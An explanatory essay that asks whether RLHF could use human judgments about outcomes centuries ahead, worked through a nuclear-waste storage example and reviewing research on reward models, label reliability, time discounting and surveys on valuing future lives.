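# Whether human judgments about the far future can be used to train AI

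## What would it mean to train an AI on judgments about the far future?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model until the second model gives its outputs high scores. Companies use the method mainly on chatbots, to make their answers more helpful and less harmful. Someone comparing two chatbot answers can see both on the screen, but a far-future judgment concerns outcomes roughly a century or more ahead, beyond the lifetime of the person judging.

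Nuclear waste calls for judgments of this kind. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, so about 97 per cent of the plutonium-239 will remain after 1,000 years. In a simplified example, a country chooses between two policies, Seal and Store. Under Seal, it buries its spent fuel in deep rock and fills in the shafts. Under Store, it keeps the fuel in steel casks at the surface and relies on each generation to inspect and replace them. Store costs less now and leaves later people free to retrieve the fuel, but it works only while someone is there to inspect the casks. The two policies may have similar results for the first century but very different results after 1,000 years.

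### From a choice to a score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the standard three-step recipe for RLHF to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. First, developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions itself. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model that gives any answer a single number. Third, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

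The link between a person's choice and the reward model's number is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives option A the score a and option B the score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model scores a description of Seal at 1.2 and a description of Store at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a judge picks Seal is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69 per cent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the judge picked Seal and 1.17 if the judge picked Store. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this penalty, so they move closer together if the judge picked Store and a little further apart if the judge picked Seal.

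The percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 per cent, so we can't tell from the scores whether both policies are good or both are dreadful. The formula also gives each option one number, which puts all the options in a single order. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, this restricts RLHF to transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

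### Where the year 3000 could come in

The most direct way to put far-future judgments into this process is to show people two descriptions of the world in 1,000 years, one under Seal and one under Store, and ask which is better. The reward model would then learn to score futures. A less direct way is to have people rate plans or advice. For example, a judge might read two memos to an energy minister, both written by the model, and pick the better one. The judge's view of the year 3000 may have only a small effect on that choice, which also depends on clarity, tone and how well each memo handles next year's budget. Developers could also write principles, as in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow an explicit list of them. A principle such as "count a death in 1,000 years the same as a death today" would affect thousands of answers, and whoever writes it has to make the far-future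 judgment.

Some experimental work is close to the second of these routes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models vote on policies, either as delegates who mirror what people say they want or as trustees who weigh people's short-term and long-term interests. Trustee votes that gave more weight to long-term interests came closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues. On issues without clear agreement, they moved closer to the models' default stances. Many questions about the year 3000 also lack expert consensus.

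Developers ordinarily rely instead on real-time judgments of individual responses, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026). The paper uses the term "alignment myopia" for this focus on immediate preferences, with too little attention to later consequences. It adds that Constitutional AI also deals mostly with isolated outputs. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning for language models generally.

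The long term in this debate is only a matter of years. Denton and colleagues worry about people who lose skills, confidence or friendships through years of relying on a chatbot, and one of their main pieces of evidence is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise slowly eroded. They want training signals that cover days, months and years. That would be a large change from present practice, but a researcher can still ask a chatbot user five years later how things turned out. Even a complete cure for alignment myopia in their sense would not help us choose between Seal and Store.

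### Three judgments in one answer

A judge who picks Seal over Store has predicted what will happen under each policy, decided how good or bad those outcomes are, and weighted them by when they would occur. The judge probably did not make these three judgments separately.

Some invented numbers show why the separation matters. Say that the extra money for Seal would save 10 lives if the country spent it on hospitals today. Say also that Seal is perfectly safe, and that if people abandon Store's casks, 1,000 people will die around the year 3000. If a death is equally bad whoever dies, a judge should pick Seal when

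chance of abandonment × 1,000 deaths × weight for the date > 10

Anna thinks abandonment is as likely as not, and gives a death in 1,000 years a tenth of the weight of a death today. Her product is 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 50, so she picks Seal. Ben puts the chance of abandonment at 5 per cent but gives future deaths full weight. His product is also 50, and he picks Seal too. Chloe shares Ben's forecast and Anna's weight, gets 5, and picks Store. (A weight of a tenth sounds harsh, but spread over 1,000 years it is a discount rate of only 0.23 per cent a year.)

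The reward model receives only the labels Seal, Seal, Store, without the reasons, so it can't distinguish Anna from Ben. Suppose a historian then finds good evidence that guarded sites last longer than people thought, and everyone lowers the chance of abandonment to 2 per cent. Anna's product falls to 2 and she switches to Store, while Ben's falls to 20 and he stays with Seal. The reward model could not have learned from the original labels which of them to follow. The valuation is easy in this example because it compares deaths with deaths. It becomes much harder when a judge has to decide how many deaths the freedom to retrieve the fuel is worth, and the label doesn't record that answer separately either. In the standard comparison judges give only their choice, but developers could ask them for the three parts separately.

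### Reliability, validity and coherence

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people who label data for AI are taking measurements, and that developers should check the labels as a scientist would check an instrument. Two of the terms they borrow from measurement theory, reliability and validity, apply directly here. Reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer to the same question. Validity is how well the answer measures what it is meant to measure, which for RLHF is what the person values. Strictly, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, validity is a property of how a score is used, not of the test. For example, a vote for Seal could be good evidence that the judge dislikes leaving chores to descendants but bad evidence of how the judge weighs distant deaths. A third property, coherence,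 is whether a single ranking can satisfy all of a person's preferences, with no cycles and no reversals between equivalent questions.

Each of these properties can hold when the others fail. For example, a judge asked which policy is better for people in 1,000 years might always pick the description that sounds like more impressive engineering. The answers would be reliable because they never change, and coherent because they fit a single ranking, but they would measure the judge's taste for engineering instead of which policy is better.

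A third policy, Recycle, would burn the fuel again in new reactors. Another judge prefers Seal to Store because it is safer, Store to Recycle because it is cheaper, and Recycle to Seal because it leaves less behind. The judge is reliable, because the answers are the same every month, but incoherent, because the preferences form a cycle. The answers may still be valid if the judge cares about safety, cost and what people leave behind but has never worked out how to weigh them against each other. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that human values are quite often like this, and that a single utility number misrepresents them. A Bradley–Terry reward model will still produce a ranking for this judge.

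A judge can be coherent without being reliable. They might rank Seal first, Store second and Recycle third on Monday, then reverse the order on Friday, without contradicting themselves on either day. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people through repeated hypothetical decisions about who should get a kidney, and found unstable preferences over a span of days.

Psychometricians usually treat reliability as a precondition for validity, as *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) does. That seems right for a single answer, but the average of several unreliable answers can still be valid. Suppose a judge's settled view of Seal is 70 out of 100, and on four occasions the judge says 50, 90, 65 and 75. Any one of these answers is a poor guide to the judge's view, but their average is exactly 70. This works only if the judge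 has a settled view for the errors to scatter around.

In practice, developers instead check whether different judges agree. Harvey and colleagues warn that judges can agree because they all misread the instructions the same way. Researchers very rarely ask the same judge twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 papers reporting it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

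### Does the judge have a preference at all?

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that this question comes before any question about how to combine people's answers. They set three conditions for treating an answer as a measurement of a preference: judges must share an understanding of what they are judging, they must already hold a view that lasts over time and across contexts, and the form of the question must capture that view without distorting it. They grant that many everyday comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, probably meet all three.

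The choice between Seal and Store raises problems with each of these. "Better for people in 1,000 years" could mean fewer deaths, more options or less upkeep. Few people already have an opinion on cask storage in the year 3000, but they will still pick an answer if the form requires one. Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". It had no midpoint, so judges could not record a tie, and the researchers then reduced the eight points to a plain A or B.

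A genuine preference, on their account, tends to have four marks, and each of them suggests a test:

- It is stable over time. The judge who picks Seal in March picks it again in June.
- It survives rewording. "A 95 per cent chance that the casks stay guarded" and "a 5 per cent chance that people abandon them" produce the same choice.
- It predicts behaviour. This is difficult to arrange for the year 3000. A judge might vote for Seal or accept a higher electricity bill to pay for it, though people have nearer reasons for doing either.
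- It fits with the person's related attitudes, for instance on other slow hazards that today's choices leave to later people.

Answers fall on a scale from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and replies to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, so it carries no information about values. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several political issues the same people, asked again months later, gave close to random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in RLHF data, where one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People assemble constructed preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. These preferences carry partial information. If a judge thinks of groundwater one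 day and of thrifty grandchildren the next, both concerns may be real, but the judge's choice depends on which came to mind first. Genuine preferences also vary in how firm they are. Some answers result from measurement faults, such as a judge misunderstanding the task, and these also reveal nothing about values.

Where far-future judgments fall on this scale is an empirical question, and there is little evidence specific to nuclear waste. Svenson and Karlsson (1989), in *Decision‐Making, Time Horizons, and Risk in the Very Long‐Term Perspective*, asked engineering students, retired people and nuclear fuel experts how far ahead people should plan for various activities, including waste management. The answers varied widely between groups and between activities, which could mean that people were improvising or that they disagreed. *Extreme long-term preservation of information*, a Swedish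 study of opinions about keeping records of nuclear waste, reports low interest in the subject. It tentatively suggests that the time-scale makes the problem hard to grasp, and that people find the geology easier to discuss because it requires no knowledge of future societies. This is some evidence that far-future judgments fall in the lower half of the scale, at least on the social part of the question.

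### The outcome never arrives

Unreliable labels are a common problem in machine learning, but for predictions a good remedy is to wait and see what happens. Two projects have trained models this way, without needing human opinions about the right answer. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a model questions each evening about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and stores the model's probabilities. The following evening, it looks up the outcomes, assigns rewards and updates the model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on events that resolved within days or several weeks, and cut its squared forecasting error by 27 per cent on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

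When FutureWorld cannot find an outcome, it marks the question as unresolved and leaves it out of the scoring. Every question about the year 3000 would be left out. Harvey and colleagues use the term "impossibility" for labels of this sort, where the judge's material does not contain enough information to settle the answer. Clearer instructions or better-paid judges will not help.

The missing outcome also makes it hard for the human judges to improve. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that its quality depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback. A person could compare waste policies for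 forty years without getting any feedback on which choices were right.

Even a message from the year 3000 could correct only part of the label. If it reported that people had abandoned the casks, it would show that Ben's 5 per cent was too low, but not whether he was right to give those deaths full weight, because that weight was never a forecast. The available checks on valuations and date weights are the judge's answers to the same question months later, answers to the same facts in different words, and related attitudes and behaviour. These checks can expose a non-attitude, but they are much less likely to expose a firm, mistaken belief about how long institutions last, because a judge who holds one will give the same answer every time.

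## Do people weigh delayed outcomes consistently?

We can check whether the weights one person gives to different dates are consistent with each other, even though we can't test whether Anna or Ben gave deaths in 1,000 years the right weight. Psychologists and economists have run such checks for about half a century, nearly always by asking people about their own money or health over delays of months or years. Most of the evidence on how people treat delay comes from these studies, though their questions are very different from ones about nuclear waste.

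### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight of an outcome at each delay, with a weight of 1 for an outcome today. Exponential discounting, the traditional choice in economics, uses a constant discount rate r:

weight after t years = 1 / (1 + r)^t

At 3 per cent, every further year divides the weight by 1.03, whether it is the first year or the five-hundredth. Hyperbolic discounting uses a different formula:

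weight after t years = 1 / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. If k is 0.03, the first year also divides the weight by 1.03, but the hundredth year divides it by only about 1.008.

Present-biased discounting, often called beta-delta discounting, treats today as special. An outcome today has a weight of 1, and any later outcome has

weight after t years = β × δ^t

δ represents ordinary exponential discounting (a δ of 0.97 is close to 3 per cent a year). A β below 1 reduces the weight of everything that does not happen immediately by the same factor. According to *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a widely used review of the older research, Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about later ones. Economists later applied it to individuals who save too little or put off unpleasant jobs.

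### The gym membership

Some discount functions lead people to make plans that they later abandon. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit of value now, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and enjoying the results is worth 30 at the step after that. Going home is worth nothing. If each step is a day and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, the three days have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth

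−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

so the person buys the membership. A day later the fee is already gone, the exercise is immediate and the enjoyment is one day away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and the person goes home. Only the date has changed, so this is time inconsistency.

An exponential discounter can't get caught this way. If each day of delay multiplies the weight by γ, the plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) beforehand. The bracket is the value of exercising on the day, and it must be positive for the plan to be worth buying. Anyone who buys the membership will therefore use it. The economist Robert Strotz recognized in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that is always time consistent. A plan is safe from reversal only if the relative weight of two dates stays the same as both come closer, which requires every further year of delay to reduce the weight by the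 same proportion. Hyperbolic discounters who return to an old spending plan will revise it to spend more sooner, as *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) explains.

When a plan spans centuries, later generations have to carry it out. Suppose that in 500 years people could repair the casks, and that the repair would kill one person but save two a century later. A judge today with k = 0.03 gives the two dates weights of 1/16 and 1/19. The life lost then counts as 0.06 and the two lives saved as 0.11, so the judge wants the repair done. People alive at the time, applying the same hyperbola from their own date, would count the life lost as 1 and the two saved as 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, so they would refuse. Today's judge could therefore choose Store because of repairs that later people would not make.

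### Departures from a constant rate

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money in a month, a year or ten years would be as good to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Falling rates like these are the main evidence for hyperbolic discounting. People also reverse their choices as hyperbolic discounting predicts. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. However, experimenters have usually asked both questions in one session and assumed that the person would switch a month later.

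Frederick and colleagues found the same decline when they compared published studies with short and long delays. But when they left out studies with average delays of a year or less, the correlation between the length of the delay and the yearly discount factor was almost exactly zero. This suggests that most of the decline happens early, which fits beta-delta discounting better than a hyperbola.

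Discount rates also depend on the size and sign of the outcome. Thaler's subjects treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, $250 as equal to $350, and $3,000 as equal to $4,000, so their rate fell from 139 to 34 to 29 per cent as the sums grew, a pattern called the magnitude effect. When he asked what they would pay for a traffic ticket if they could delay payment, the implied rates were much lower than for comparable gains. In many studies, a substantial share of people would rather take a loss at once than wait for it. Some researchers attribute this gap between gains and losses to wording, because it vanished when Shelley (1993) described the options neutrally. But Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt still found a gap when they used neutral wording with 70 students in Rotterdam (*Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses*). Deaths from nuclear waste are large losses, so rates measured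 with small cash gains are probably too high to apply to them.

How people value a delay also depends on which date they start from. George Loewenstein (1988) found that people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately demanded $126 to wait a year. Scholten and Read explain in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* that the effect is reversed for payments, which people discount less when they delay them than when they bring them forward. A judge could therefore give different answers about "postponing" a leak and "bringing forward" the same leak.

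In *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, Read (2001) proposed another explanation for falling rates. Frederick and colleagues describe a test in which Read measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within it. People discounted more over the three periods combined than over the undivided 24 months, a pattern called subadditivity, and the rates for the three periods were about equal. To use invented numbers, people might take 10 per cent off for each eight-month period, which leaves 73 per cent of the value, but only 20 per cent off when asked about all 24 months at once. Thaler compared long intervals with short ones, so subadditivity alone could have produced his result. The pattern does not always hold. In Scholten and Read's *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, people discount some intervals more when the intervals are left whole.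 In both cases, ten questions about successive centuries may not give the same total discount as one question about a millennium.

Describing a delay as "in twelve months" or as a calendar date may affect people's answers. Read and others (2005) found that a hyperbola fitted answers better than an exponential when the questions gave delays, but not when they gave dates. But Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Discounting Health and Money*, note that DeHart and Odum (2015) tried a wider range of delays and found that the hyperbola fitted better with dates as well.

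Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, measured how common these anomalies are among 13,629 people in 61 countries. They used hypothetical sums and delays of 12 to 24 months. Americans, for instance, began by choosing between $500 now and $550 in a year. The researchers looked for five anomalies, and 54 per cent of people showed at least one. About 40 per cent discounted gains more than losses, 14 per cent showed the magnitude effect and 11 per cent showed subadditivity, which had a stricter criterion. Differences between individuals were much larger than those between countries. Most of the anomalies were less common where inflation was high, perhaps because people there kept choosing the earlier money. Their answers were consistent, but we can learn little from them about how much those people would sacrifice for a later benefit under better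 conditions.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Frederick and colleagues doubt that these anomalies are mistakes. People generally stand by their discounting patterns when they see them, whereas they often admit a plain logical error once someone points it out. The magnitude effect also grew when people judged a small and a large sum one after the other, which suggests that they thought it was right to apply a lower discount rate to the large sum.

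Newer evidence suggests that discount rates fall with delay because people miscalculate. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments and "atemporal mirrors", which involve the same arithmetic but are paid immediately. For example, a mirror of $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 per cent is worth $50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, and any other answer is an error. People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times, so their answers followed a hyperbolic pattern even though no time was involved. The same people's answers about mirrors and real delays had a correlation of 0.34. People who felt confident about their choices between dated payments discounted almost exponentially.

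This doesn't rule out present bias, which Enke and colleagues think researchers can still measure cleanly by delaying both payments equally. But a hyperbola fitted to human answers may partly reflect people's errors in compounding percentages in their heads. Compounding 3 per cent over 500 years is much harder than shrinking $50 twelve times.

Most researchers have also introduced errors by assuming that $200 is worth exactly twice as much to a person as $100. Suppose the value of money to someone rises with its square root, and their true discount rate is 5 per cent a year. They would need $275.63 in a year to match $250 now, and a researcher who makes the usual assumption would record a rate of about 10 per cent. Abdellaoui and colleagues first measured how each student valued different sums, then measured discounting. Rates still fell with delay, but less than in earlier work. A constant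 rate gave the best fit for about 40 per cent of the students, and there was little support for the beta-delta formula.

The "direct method" avoids the problem by keeping the benefit the same and changing only its timing. Attema and colleagues used it in home interviews with 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region. A 40-year-old, for example, imagined 20 years of mild back pain and chose between relief from age 40 to 50 and relief from age 50 to 60. The interviewer moved the dividing age until the person found the two options about equally good. Someone who does not discount will settle on 50, while someone who settles on 43.5 gives the first three and a half years as much total weight as the following sixteen and a half. The interviewer then divided each part again with further questions, and together the answers trace the discount function.

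The median rates were 6.5 per cent a year for money and 2.2 per cent for health, far below Thaler's. Constant discounting best described about half the people in each domain, but only 28 per cent in both. About 44 per cent had negative rates for health, meaning they gave later relief more weight than earlier relief. Many other studies could not have detected such people. In *A systematic review of unique methods for measuring discount rates*, Lipman and Attema identified 83 records of distinct methods and found that only about a quarter of the methods allow negative rates.

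The direct method has not settled whether people weigh delayed outcomes consistently. Another study that made no assumptions about the value of outcomes found that hyperbolic functions fitted better. A recent meta-analysis concluded that people tend to discount health more than money, the reverse of the Paris result.

RLHF mostly relies on choices, so it matters whether choosing gives the same results as other elicitation methods. Hardisty and colleagues (2013) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in the future amount that would be as good as $300 now. In their first experiment, the choice lists offered future amounts of up to $85,000, and choosing produced higher discount rates than matching. In the second, the lists went up to only about $10,000, and choosing produced lower rates. Participants seem to have used the lists as a guide to what amount was reasonable. In the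 first experiment, people who saw a list before the matching questions also had higher discount rates when matching.

Choices predicted real behaviour, including smoking and credit-card use, better than matching did, with average correlations of about 0.18 for choices and 0.10 for matching. Choices between Seal and Store may therefore reveal something real about the judges, but the people who write the options will partly determine the date weight that the reward model learns.

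### From 5 years to 500

Even if researchers solved all these problems and obtained perfect answers about short delays, they would still have to choose a formula to extend those answers to the far future. The weights below come from exponential discounting at 3 per cent and hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.03.

| Delay | Exponential, 3% | Hyperbola, k = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.86 | 0.87 |
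| 20 years | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 500 years | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 16 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 6.9 trillion | 1 in 31 |

At 5 years, the exponential and the hyperbola are so close that a change in wording could easily hide the difference. At 500 years, one life now equals about 2.6 million lives under the exponential and 16 under the hyperbola. Knowing that people are biased towards the present doesn't help much to choose between them, because a beta-delta discounter with a β of 0.7 and the same 3 per cent rate is also biased towards the present, but would equate one life now with about 3.7 million lives in 500 years.

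The difference changes the choice between Seal and Store. If there is a 50% chance that people will abandon the casks, causing 1,000 deaths in the year 3000, the expected toll is 500 deaths. Under the hyperbola, those count as much as 16 deaths today. That is more than the 10 lives that the extra money for Seal could save in hospitals, so Seal is the better choice. Under the exponential, the same 500 deaths count for less than a billionth of one death today, so Store is better.

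Longer experiments would help only a little. Some of Hardisty's subjects answered questions about city rebates 50 years away, an unusually long delay for this research. By then the two curves are well apart, at 0.23 and 0.40, so careful questions might distinguish them. But a person could discount at 3 per cent for 50 years and not at all afterwards, and no answer about the first 50 years would reveal it. Agreeing that the rate is constant would not be enough either, because the result depends heavily on which rate is used. The two medians from Paris come from people thinking about their own back pain and purchasing power over the next 20 years. If we extend those medians to 500 years, one unit now equals about 53,000 units then at the health rate and 47 trillion at the money rate.

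### When a falling rate is reasonable

If the data can't choose between the curves, an argument about how people ought to discount might. One such argument comes from Sozou (1998), and Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains how it starts. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a promised reward will still be available when it falls due, it makes sense to give it 60 per cent of its value. With a known and constant risk of loss λ, the chance of survival is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. Usually the risk is unknown, so we have to average over the possible values of λ. If their probabilities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k, the average is

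∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

with λ running from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbola. The weight falls more slowly at long delays because a promise that has already lasted for decades is probably one of the safer ones.

A person who discounts for this reason need not go back on their plans. Strotz's result applies to people who restart the same discount function every day, but this person updates theirs as time passes without a disaster. In the cask repair example, suppose k = 0.03 reflects an unknown risk that the later lives will not be there to save. After 500 years without such a disaster, people should conclude that the risk is low and reduce k to 0.03/16, or about 0.002. They would then count the two lives as 1.7 and make the repair, as today's judge wanted.

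Martin Weitzman made a related argument that when the long-run interest rate is uncertain, one should average the weights instead of the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. At 5 years the average weight is 0.87, about the same as at a steady 3 per cent. At 500 years the 5 per cent case contributes almost nothing, and the average weight is about 1 in 290, equivalent to a steady rate of 1.1 per cent. As the delay grows, the equivalent rate approaches the lowest possible rate. Farmer and Geanakoplos, in *Hyperbolic discounting is rational*, likewise defend hyperbolic discounting when future discount rates are uncertain.

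These arguments make falling rates defensible, but they rest on forecasts of what will survive and what investments will earn. They give no reason to think that a death matters less because it happens later. This makes the date weights collected from judges hard to interpret. Anna's weight of a tenth might reflect pure time preference, or it might reflect her doubt that anyone will live near the casks in the year 3000. If it reflects doubt, and developers multiply it by a separate estimate of the chance that people will live there, they will count that doubt twice.

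## Do people count future lives for less?

The studies of money and back pain were about people's own futures. Deaths from nuclear waste in the year 3000 would happen to strangers, and someone who hates waiting a month for $20 may still think a stranger's death is equally bad whenever it happens. A smaller group of studies covers strangers' lives, with delays of up to a century.

### One life now for 45 in a century

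The best-known figures come from a telephone survey of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991, reported in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994). In one version, the interviewer said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford either Programme A, which would save 100 lives now, or Programme B, which would save 200 lives in 25 years, but not both. People who chose A were then usually asked to choose again with more lives saved by B, and people who chose B were asked again with fewer. Other households got similar questions with delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

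If someone treats Y lives after T years as equal to one life now, each later life has a weight of 1/Y. The researchers turned this into a yearly rate r with the continuous form of exponential discounting:

1/Y = e^(−rT), so r = ln(Y) / T

A single choice only puts a limit on a person's discount rate. Anyone who prefers saving 100 lives now to saving 500 lives in 25 years must have a rate above ln(5)/25, or 6.4 per cent. In the survey, 51 per cent of people preferred the 100 lives, so the median rate for that delay was slightly higher. The researchers varied the numbers across households to estimate the trade-off at which the public split evenly.

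| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now (median) | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |

The discount rate falls with delay, as it does for money. But people disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Offered a choice between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 lives in a century, 47 per cent still chose the 100. Raising the number of later lives per present life from 45 to 70 changed that share by only about three percentage points, so few people's own exchange rate lay in that range. Among people given a ten-year delay, 12 per cent said that no number of future lives would change their minds. At the other extreme, about 10 per cent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

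Cropper and colleagues kept their question abstract because more concrete versions had failed in written pretests. Those versions described particular programmes, including some for disposing of hazardous waste. Support for the later programme did not rise when it saved more lives, because people were reacting to other features, such as incinerators, which they disliked. In comparisons of Seal and Store, feelings about burying things, or about guards and fences, could just as easily hide whatever weight a judge gives to the year 3000.

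### Other questions, other answers

In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) used several versions of a survey to ask 401 people about saving lives now or in the future, and showed that how much people appear to discount future lives depends heavily on the question. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) lists his seven elicitation methods as choice, matching, rating, total, sequence, equity and context. With many of these methods, respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Matching produced lower discount rates than choice.

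The equity format gave a very different result from the telephone surveys. In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017), people chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in "your generation", and the other would save 100 in your generation, 100 in your children's and 100 in your grandchildren's. Eighty per cent of people chose the even split. By the medians from Cropper and colleagues, the first programme should have won easily, because if generations are 25 years apart, the even split is worth only 100 + 100/6 + 100/11, or about 126 present lives.

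Frederick's explanation is that each question format brings some considerations, such as uncertainty, to mind and suppresses others. A programme that would save lives in 100 years makes people wonder whether it will work. Dividing lives among three generations probably makes them think about fairness. He also suspected that when an interviewer asks people to choose between different numbers of lives now and later, they may infer that they ought to discount to some extent, since "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". The matching format doesn't suggest any particular exchange rate.

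The equity format is also leading, though, because an even split looks fair. Someone who counts every life the same should find the two programmes equally good, since both save 300. Many of the 80 per cent must have liked the evenness itself or given later lives extra weight. Their answers are good evidence against heavy discounting, but weaker evidence that people are impartial.

Graham and colleagues had the same worry when they put a similar question to nearly 10,000 British adults in face-to-face interviews between 2013 and 2015. Each person saw a card with three policies that would cost the same, start next year and run for 30 years. The health policies differed in how many lives they would save in the respondent's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's:

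- Policy A would save 3 million, 2 million and 1 million.
- Policy B would save none, 3 million and 3 million.
- Policy C would save 2 million in each. In later months, the researchers changed it to 1 million, 2 million and 3 million, so that no policy offered equal shares.

Other respondents saw flood policies with the same pattern, in hundreds of disastrous floods prevented. The table gives the percentage who chose each policy.

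| Question | A | B | C | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, C equal | 13 | 26 | 54 | 8 |
| Lives, C rising | 23 | 22 | 51 | 5 |
| Floods, C equal | 29 | 26 | 40 | 6 |
| Floods, C rising | 32 | 21 | 40 | 8 |

Every health policy saves 6 million lives in total, so anyone who discounts later generations at all should choose A, but only a minority did. When there was no equal option, 73 per cent chose a policy that would save more lives in later generations than in their own.

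These answers don't look impartial either. A person who gives every life the same weight has no reason to prefer any of the three policies, but few people said they had no preference (the card did not list that answer, so they had to volunteer it). It is also odd that Policy C's share dropped by only three points after a change that moved a million saved lives from the respondents' own generation to their grandchildren's. People may have been generous, or they may have seen C as a compromise between A and B without paying much attention to the numbers.

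The wording also leaves it unclear whether the question is about time at all. The policies run for the same 30 years, and many of the children and grandchildren are already alive, so some people may have thought they were choosing between the old and the young. Cropper and colleagues found that the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. In the British data, a preference for saving the young would look like concern for the future. That preference should matter less for floods that damage buildings, and more people did favour their own generation when asked about those floods. Graham and colleagues had chosen floods for a different reason, because they suspected that saving children's and grandchildren's lives was an especially emotional subject.

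### What a single weight can contain

In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) distinguishes discounting an outcome because it will do less good from discounting the good itself, and only the second can be pure time preference. Many people in the telephone surveys gave reasons about how much good the later programme would do. Among those who always chose the present programme over delays of 25 and 50 years, 31 per cent said technology would provide other ways to save future people, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which is the closest of the common answers to pure time preference. About 7 per cent said the life saved might be their own or a relative's.

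The interviewers had stated the future deaths as facts, but people evidently replaced some of those facts with their own forecasts. Suppose that someone gives the median answer of 45 later lives for one life now. They think there is a one in three chance that the programme will work as promised in a century, and a one in three chance that new medicine will not have made it unnecessary. They also care a fifth as much about a stranger in the next century as about a fellow citizen today. Their weight for a later life is

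1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/45

without any pure time preference. If developers used this 1/45 to score Seal and Store, they would be applying someone's doubts about a pollution programme, and their hopes for medicine, to steel casks.

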